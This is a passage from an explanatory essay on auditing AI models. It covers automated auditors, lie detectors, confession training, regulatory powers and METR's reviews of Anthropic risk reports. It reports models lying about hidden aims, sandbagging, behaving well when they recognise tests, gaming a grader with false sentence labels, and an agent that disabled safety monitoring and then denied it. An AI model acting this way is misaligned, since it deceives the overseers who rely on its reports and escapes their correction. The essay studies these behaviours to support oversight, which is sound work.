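Petri runs many seeds in parallel, and the current version comes with more than 170, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A machine does the live questioning, and people read the results afterwards as a written report. They can see what the auditor asked and how the model replied, which is more than a table of test scores would show, but they can't ask questions that the auditor didn't ask.

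Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such a report helps another investigator. They ran an early version of Petri on each of their 56 models with 106 seeds and let the investigator read the 50 most worrying transcripts. With the transcripts, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 per cent to 30.9 per cent, though they helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, the investigator recognised a model that gives in to users who are wrong. But it recognised a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60.

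The investigator seems to have trusted the transcripts too much. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs its questions tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Many of Petri's seeds concern dramatic sabotage, which none of these models had learned. The overall drop is small and runs on the same model are not independent, so it could partly be due to chance. Still, a report can make questioning worse by directing it at whatever the report's author was looking for.

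### Asking whether an answer was a lie

An overseer who can't guess a model's secret can still ask whether a particular answer was a lie. Researchers usually call a false statement a lie if the model gives the right answer when they ask the same question neutrally. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that GPT-3.5 never owned up when they asked "Did you just lie?" It stood by its lies in more than 80 per cent of cases when they asked other follow-up questions. So they tried asking about something else. After each statement, they put 48 fixed yes-or-no questions to the model, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia or whether it is ever wrong to lie. Some were nonsense. They returned the model to the same point before each question, so that no answer could influence another, and combined the answers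 with a logistic regression:

*P*(lie) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>48</sub>*x*<sub>48</sub>)</sup>)

Each *x* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights *b* came from 1,792 answers that GPT-3.5 gave after being told to lie or tell the truth.

Pacchiardi and colleagues measured their lie detector by its *AUC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their detector scored above 0.99 on instructed lies about new topics, but 0.76 when the model lied to reach a goal, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed. When the model lied by agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion, the detector scored 0.42, worse than guessing. That score rose to 0.74 when the detector used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of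 its answers.

Later researchers had more success with the direct question. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a November 2025 summary of work by Anthropic's researchers, compares several techniques in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. When asked separately to classify its own statements, a model achieved an AUC between 0.82 and 0.88. Training on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 65 per cent.

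Models that researchers have trained to lie may differ from models that say false things for other reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. These models often make false claims about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. A censored model asked to classify its own answers did so almost as accurately as an uncensored model. Other techniques, such as making the model continue a text outside the usual chat format, led to more truthful answers, but none removed all the false claims.

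The best results so far come from Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They used pressure, role play and misleading hints to get models to lie, then asked whether the model had lied. The AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for a large model, Qwen3-235B, and 0.46 to 0.80 for the smaller Gemma-3-27B. Even smaller models scored close to chance. Training Gemma models to spot their own lies raised the AUC to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on others.

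The AUC of 0.98 measures how well the model's probability of answering "yes" separates lies from truths, not how often the model admits to lying. A model could answer "no" every time and still score well if "yes" became slightly more probable after a lie. Hopkins and colleagues also got better results when they showed a model the transcript and asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when they asked the model whether it had lied itself. The evidence was apparently in the transcript, where a separate reader could find it without questioning the model.

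### When the secret isn't in the transcript

A transcript may contain no sign that a model lied about a hidden aim. In *"Did you lie?"* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide aims or beliefs. One of the models believes that the user is a woman. If the user asks outright, it says it has no information about the user's gender. But if the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb.

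Asking for the translation worked better than asking about the secret, because the reply was a sample of the model's behaviour. When Cooney and colleagues built models with a gender secret on the newer of two base models, those models acted on the belief, in their replies or visible reasoning, in 78 per cent of tasks like this. But an overseer would have to suspect the secret before thinking of the right task.

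The table compares three detectors on models instructed to lie about simple facts and on models trained to keep a secret. It gives each detector's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. A detector that never flags an answer scores 0.50.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
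| Internal activity while the model makes the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Cooney and colleagues set each detector to flag about 1 per cent of ordinary answers. If that false-alarm rate also held for the models with secrets, a detector scoring 0.65 would catch about 31 per cent of the lies. The method with unrelated questions would catch about 1 per cent, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

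Training was only part of the reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model written instructions to keep the gender secret, the detectors in the first two rows also did badly, so they probably can't detect this kind of lie at all. The detector in the last row still scored 0.85 on this model, which suggests that training made the lie harder to detect.

A judge model that read the visible reasoning before each answer scored 0.82. That score is inflated because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning mentioned the secret. Suppose the judge did as well elsewhere, misclassifying 18 per cent of lies and 18 per cent of honest answers. If one answer in ten were a lie, only about a third of the answers it flagged would be lies. Cooney and colleagues add that catching lies this way may become harder as models grow more capable, particularly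 if the models get better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

Selecting examples by their reasoning was meant to solve a problem that affects this whole line of research. To test a lie detector, researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they say, but showing that a model has such a belief is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models that were supposed to have secrets and found little evidence that most of them held such beliefs. Some may simply have learned to give a false answer. If a detector judged one of these models honest, it would appear to have failed even though the model had not lied.

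### Training models to own up

Developers can also train a model to report on itself. Shenoy and colleagues started with hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour. They trained a single small add-on, called an *introspection adapter*, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models with behaviours that were not covered in its training.

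With the adapter, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of runs on the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 per cent for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only a point. The replica of the model from the 2025 game revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the aim behind them, which was to score well with the reward model, so an overseer would have had to work that out from the 16 admissions.

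The adapter also produces false confessions. In Taylor and colleagues' study, 33.0 per cent of answers from the two sandbagging models described some kind of sandbagging, as did 15.8 per cent of those from comparable models that didn't sandbag. A single such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model sandbags, raising the probability from 10 per cent to about 19 per cent if one model in ten does. Asking many times gives more information, because both sandbagging models made the claim more often than any of the others. But an overseer needs those other models for comparison, as well as enough access to attach the adapter.

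*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to produce *confessions*. After the model has answered a user, it receives a fixed request to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one and note anything it was unsure about. During training, OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated.

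In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence with the required word count, regardless of its actual length, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader. The model's answers became better at fooling the grader, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all its failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story.

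Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4 per cent chance that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess about 9 per cent of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it failed to confess 44 per cent. OpenAI gives no overall false-alarm rate, so the 4.4 per cent figure doesn't show how much weight a confession deserves.

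OpenAI attributes most of the missed cases to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Training for honest confessions can't fix that confusion. OpenAI doesn't report how the method works on models trained to keep a secret, which is where the lie detectors failed. Since the request is always the same, a confession is closer to a written report by the model than to live questioning, although an overseer could use it to decide what to ask next.

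### Why a model's answers mislead

A model may give a false account of itself because it has no access to the real reason for its answer. Hopkins and colleagues showed models a series of examples in which a star marked the correct option, then asked a question with the star next to a wrong one. One question was how best to record the size, number and weight of fish in several lakes. The model chose a chart when there was no star, but switched to a graph when the star marked that option. Asked to explain, it said that a graph was the best way to compare measurements and didn't mention the star.

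Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that writes the model's explanation may not have access to what made the model choose the starred answer. They haven't tested this by looking inside the model. If they are right, asking more questions would only produce further plausible reasons. An overseer could learn more by removing the star and asking the original question again.

Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that much apparent deception by models is reflexive rather than planned. Hopkins and colleagues repeat their comparison with a stick insect, which misleads birds without planning to. Smith and Chughtai add that many of the difficulties in testing deception detectors also apply to interrogating a model with follow-up questions. A reflexive false answer can also be dangerous, but there is no plan behind it for the overseer to uncover.

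Models also tend to give the answer the questioner seems to want. Hopkins and colleagues found that a significant minority of answers changed to match a user's mistaken opinion. An overseer who asks "You were trying to deceive me, weren't you?" may get a yes for the same reason. Similarly, when Sheshadri and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often claimed faults it didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

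A model's role can also change its answers. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a model playing a drug company's press officer was told to play down possible contamination, and it blamed a recall on faulty packaging. Greater ability doesn't solve this problem. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models give more accurate answers but are not more honest.

False answers of this kind also occur in real work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent moving a program to a new system had removed part of the company's safety monitoring and then told the user that it hadn't, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the removal might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Asking the agent would have misled the user, while comparing the program before and after the move would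 have shown that the monitor was gone. Overseers therefore need a record that doesn't depend on the AI system they are questioning.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations of a certain kind. If it took simulations for real, an auditor who ran 100 of them would almost certainly see it misbehave at least once. But if the model recognises nine simulations in ten and behaves well in those, the rate falls to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of seeing any misbehaviour in 100 tries drops to 39 per cent. This problem particularly affects automated auditors, because they invent the people, files and tools in their scenarios, and a careless detail can show the model that a scenario is fake. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes changes to make the scenarios more realistic for this reason. An auditor can also use real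 tasks and files, which contain fewer signs of a test, but then a model that misbehaves can do real damage.

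## How should evaluations and audits combine reports and questioning?

An auditor who can't rely on a model's account of itself can question the developer's staff and compare their answers with the company's records. Developers can usually choose whether to take part, but regulators in the European Union and the United States can legally require them to answer.

### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose* models (those that can do a wide range of tasks), such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint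 outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Before using either power, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the developer. This is the closest thing to live questioning in the two articles, but neither specifies who must attend, what record the Office must keep or whether staff must answer without preparation. A developer that gives false or misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it has used either power.

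The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days after sending the subpoenas, on 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may never learn what the testimony added to the documents.

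The EU and the FTC collect documents and ask questions in opposite orders. If investigators already have the documents, they can ask an executive about an incident before revealing what the documents show. Holding a dialogue first loses that advantage, because the developer learns what interests the regulator before handing anything over. But if the regulator doesn't know which documents exist, a dialogue helps it ask for the right ones.

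### What reviewers learned by asking

The best-documented questioning of developers is voluntary. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In the first of these reports, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers read an unredacted draft and sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist* of assumptions they expected to rely on. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for revealing bad intentions in its visible reasoning. A model penalised this way may keep those intentions but learn to leave them out of its reasoning.

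Anthropic first replied that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. This was live questioning, because the reviewers chose their follow-up after hearing the first answer. It was slow, though, as the review ran from August to October.

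Nothing in the review suggests that Anthropic had been hiding the problem. The company apparently didn't know the answer, and the question was useful because it made the company check. In the lie-detection experiments, by contrast, the respondent knew the answer and the interviewer had to draw it out.

The reviewers also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers to the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one person before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, because if one employee in five knew of a problem and would mention it, a single interview would reveal it 20 per cent of the time and ten interviews 89 per cent.

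For the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives some of the answers. Anthropic told the reviewers that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. A basic manual check suggested that those tasks were no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than its published score implied. The disclosure made the reviewers slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

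Most of the answers reassured the reviewers, who dropped some objections and rated another as less serious. They marked several points as "resolved by private correspondence", but were still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden bad goals from Anthropic's tests. However, they were questioning one well-informed party with an interest in the outcome, like the judges who questioned a single AI consultant about COVID-19 and moved towards whatever position it argued for. Because the answers are private, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers accepted them because they were true or because they were persuasive.

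Anthropic surveyed 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, even with modest improvements to its tools. Eleven put the chance of the model doing so within three months below 50 per cent, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic went back to the last five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's reviewers also learned, through correspondence, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this person "was clearly answering something different". The reviewers considered the published claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

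METR also worried that a follow-up conversation might push employees towards safer-sounding answers, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Even without pressure, following up with only one group corrects mistakes in only one direction, which makes the final count look safer than it should. Some of the eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody went back to them. Anthropic could have avoided this by following up with everyone, or with a random selection from both groups.

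METR (2026) judged the evidence in that report inadequate but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Questioning exposed a weakness in the report, but evidence from outside the company contributed more to the final judgment.

### More questions or more access?

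The reviewers of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the text for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". The reviewers of the section on automated research also had extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

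The two reviews cover different subjects, and the second team had much more to work with than answers to its questions, so the second review doesn't prove that questioning works. That review came out of a larger project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks on the project. They held about fifteen interviews and also examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, so nobody can say how much of what they learned came from the interviews.

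Reviewers made at least one discovery because they had a fuller written report, without needing live questioning. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. From figures in that version, the reviewers calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

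Readers of the finished assessment see much less of the evidence than the reviewers did. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the supporting evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to trust the auditor much as it would otherwise have had to trust the developer. At the Supreme Court, by contrast, anyone can read the questions and answers on the same day.

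Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before anyone asks a question. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and had found three. In August 2026, while compiling material for outside investigators, its staff found a batch of transcripts that the first scan had missed, and scanning it revealed a fourth case, SecurityWeek reported. For the outside investigation, Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

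In contrast, the same organisation used only records to investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* lists more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and reasoned. Such records can show what happened without relying on anyone's memory, but they can't explain why the company had set things up that way.

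The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, proposed in 2026 that auditors state how much assurance their access allows. Its scale has four levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. The 2025 sabotage review would probably rank near the bottom, since the reviewers took many answers on trust. A scale like this would stop a developer from presenting a few friendly interviews as a full inspection. But the higher levels require more time and more people who know the company's secrets, which increases the risk of leaks.

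### Can anyone predict the questions?

A developer that can guess an auditor's questions can rehearse the answers with its staff or train its model on the questions. Lawyers rehearse in a similar way in *moot courts*, where colleagues play the judges. Neal Katyal, who argued a case about tariffs before the Supreme Court in 2025, said in a TED talk that an AI tool had "predicted the contours of the very argument I would face".

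Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested eight simulators built on language models. Each received the facts of a case, the legal question and the argument so far, and wrote what a particular justice might ask next. To test how well the simulators predicted the issues, the researchers gave them only a lawyer's opening statement from each of 30 stretches of argument. The simulators generated questions from all nine justices, and the researchers repeated this three times. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 per cent of the legal issues in the real exchange, but the best simulator covered only 41 per cent when a question had to address every part of an issue.

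So the topics are fairly predictable, but the precise questions are much less so. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues note in *Facts & Fictions* that Josh Blackman, who helped build one of the models that forecast the Court's decisions, made the same criticism of Katyal's tool. He found that many of its questions shared only a topic with the real ones. Even the 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because a simulator that asks enough questions will eventually touch on most issues, and Zhang and colleagues did not count the unproductive questions. They also did not compare the simulator with an experienced lawyer who had read the briefs.

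A developer could probably use a model to extract most of an auditor's likely topics from its own system card. Auditors therefore shouldn't count on surprising the respondent with a new topic, and should try to do so with detailed questions and follow-ups. They can also use a model to list the obvious questions, get written answers, and keep the live session for whatever those answers leave open.

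Letting an AI system conduct the live session is riskier. Zhang and colleagues had lawyers in their test abandon their own case and argue for the other side, and the AI simulators challenged this less than 10 per cent of the time. An auditor who misses a reversal like that loses much of the advantage of asking in person. The best simulators caught more than 80 per cent of the planted errors in seven out of ten categories, but all of them struggled with misused numbers and poor samples, which an auditor should look for in an evaluation report.

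These weaknesses are easy to overlook. The simulated questions were more combative than the justices' own, so a tough tone doesn't show that the questioner is following the answers. When people compared questions for realism, the best simulator scored 56 per cent and the real justices 41 per cent, partly because real justices also make dull procedural remarks. The simulators used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind today's best, so newer models might notice more.

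### Before the questioning starts

An auditor should read the report, write down the probability that its main claim is true, and do the same after the questioning. The appeals judges Bright and Arnold could say how often argument changed their minds only because they had noted their earlier views. METR did something similar in 2026, reviewing the sabotage report as it first arrived and again after Anthropic had revised it. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review, but that measures how much the document improved, not how far the answers moved the reviewers. People tend to defend a verdict they have written down early, but a probability is easier to revise than a yes or no, especially if nobody outside the team has seen it.

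The auditor should also decide in advance how much the answers can count. Otherwise the auditor can give better evidence too little weight after a conversation, as the students did when they predicted grades after an interview. An auditor could list the answers that would raise or lower the estimate and limit how far each can move it. METR already grades each issue by whether it would change the report's conclusion, but it gives no rule for how many minor issues add up to a serious one.

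Fixed scoring works badly when evaluators find something unexpected. A scoring sheet written in August 2025 might well have had no line for a developer discovering that its first answer was wrong. Letting evaluators score unexpected findings solves this but brings back some of the discretion the sheet was supposed to limit.

Some of the questions should be random, because an interactive proof fails if the prover knows the challenges beforehand. Suppose a report makes 200 checkable claims and ten are wrong. An auditor who picks 20 at random and asks for the evidence has about a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong claim. If only one claim is wrong, the chance is 10 per cent, and an experienced auditor's suspicions are probably a better guide. Random questions also make audits harder to compare, since one developer may get easier questions than another. Asking every developer some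 of the same questions would allow some comparison, but developers would soon learn to prepare for them.

### During and after the questioning

Auditors should check answers against logs wherever they can, given cases like the OpenAI agent that denied removing safety monitoring. Without a log, a follow-up question may only produce another claim they can't check. In its 2025 review, METR asked how much more computing power had gone into newer models and received estimates that it could not directly verify.

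Ideally the auditor has the log before the interview and asks about the event before revealing the log, as in the experiments with withheld evidence. But developers may stop inviting auditors who try to catch their staff out, so this approach suits regulators with legal powers better than auditors who need an invitation. Logs also contain trade secrets and users' private messages. They are often too large for people to read, and automated searches can leave things out, as the missed batch of transcripts at Anthropic shows. The developer usually keeps the logs, so the auditor needs a way to check that they are complete.

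An informed opponent could tell the auditor where to look. In the experiments on programming problems, a critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit of a debate. An audit could therefore start with a written critique by someone who has seen the same evidence as the developer, without needing a full debate. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews its risk reports, and Anthropic has shared drafts of those reviews with outside reviewers. The team knows the systems well but works for the company it is criticising. Engineers at a rival company would be just as knowledgeable and far more motivated, but Anthropic most wants to keep its secrets from them. A second audit firm bound by confidentiality may be the best compromise, though it would know less. Any critic whose job is to find faults may also exaggerate them.

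The person who decides doesn't have to be the one who asks the questions. The students who watched an expert interview possible liars did well without asking anything themselves. If one team asks the questions and another judges from the transcript, the judges are less exposed to the respondent's charm and have no line of questioning of their own to defend. A third party can also check the transcript.

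The drawback is that the judges depend on someone else's choice of questions and may adopt that person's suspicions, as the AI investigator seemed to do when it read Petri's transcripts. Judges could write down their own concerns before reading the transcript, then send back one round of further questions. This makes the audit slower and gives more people access to confidential material.

### A trial of what questioning adds

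Nobody has measured how any of these choices affects the accuracy of a real audit. A trial could at least measure how much information questioning a model adds. Researchers would prepare a set of models, half with a hidden flaw and half without. A separate team, not told which models were flawed, would run standard tests on each and write a report like a short system card.

The researchers would then assign auditors at random to two groups. Everyone would read a report and record a first judgement. One group would then question the model for two hours, while the other would spend two more hours reading the report. Both would then record a final judgement. The second group is necessary because some auditors would change their minds after two more hours of reading, even without questioning the model.

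The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the improvement. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of correct judgements with the report alone and *p*<sub>2</sub> the share with questioning as well, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

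| Correct with the report alone | Correct with questioning too | Independent judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | about 60 |
| 70% | 85% | about 120 |
| 70% | 80% | about 290 |
| 70% | 75% | about 1,250 |

A rise from 70 to 80 per cent would be worth detecting, so 290 per group is a sensible target. Detecting the smaller rise in the invented example at the start, from 78 to 84 per cent, would require about 670 per group.

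These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but a good auditor will tend to be right about many models. If each auditor judges *m* models and the correlation between one auditor's results is *ρ*, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten models each and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 550 judgements from 55 auditors. The researchers also need many different models, or the result will mostly reflect the quirks of a few.

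The trial's 1,100 judgements would take 4,400 hours at four hours each. The eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours, if its two and a half staff worked 40-hour weeks, so the trial would take about as much labour as four such assessments. A government institute or a group of developers could afford that, though finding 110 competent auditors might be harder than paying them.

Besides overall accuracy, the researchers should report how often auditors miss flawed models and how often they condemn sound ones. Questioning might make auditors more suspicious of every model, so that they catch more flaws but also condemn more sound models. Detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent in the share of flawed models caught would require 290 independent judgements of flawed models in each group, which doubles the size of the trial.

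A third group could read the report and a transcript of another auditor's questions and the model's answers. Comparing this group with the one that asked its own questions would show whether auditors gain from choosing the questions themselves or only from having the answers. That difference is likely to be smaller. If auditors were right 80 per cent of the time with transcripts and 85 per cent with live questioning, the trial would need about 900 judgements in each of these two groups to detect the difference.

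Testing interviews with staff would be harder, because researchers can't copy an engineer. They could recruit small teams to train the models, tell some teams about a flaw, and leave others to discover or miss it. Paying the teams when their model passes, and the auditors when they are right, would create the same conflict of interest as a real audit.
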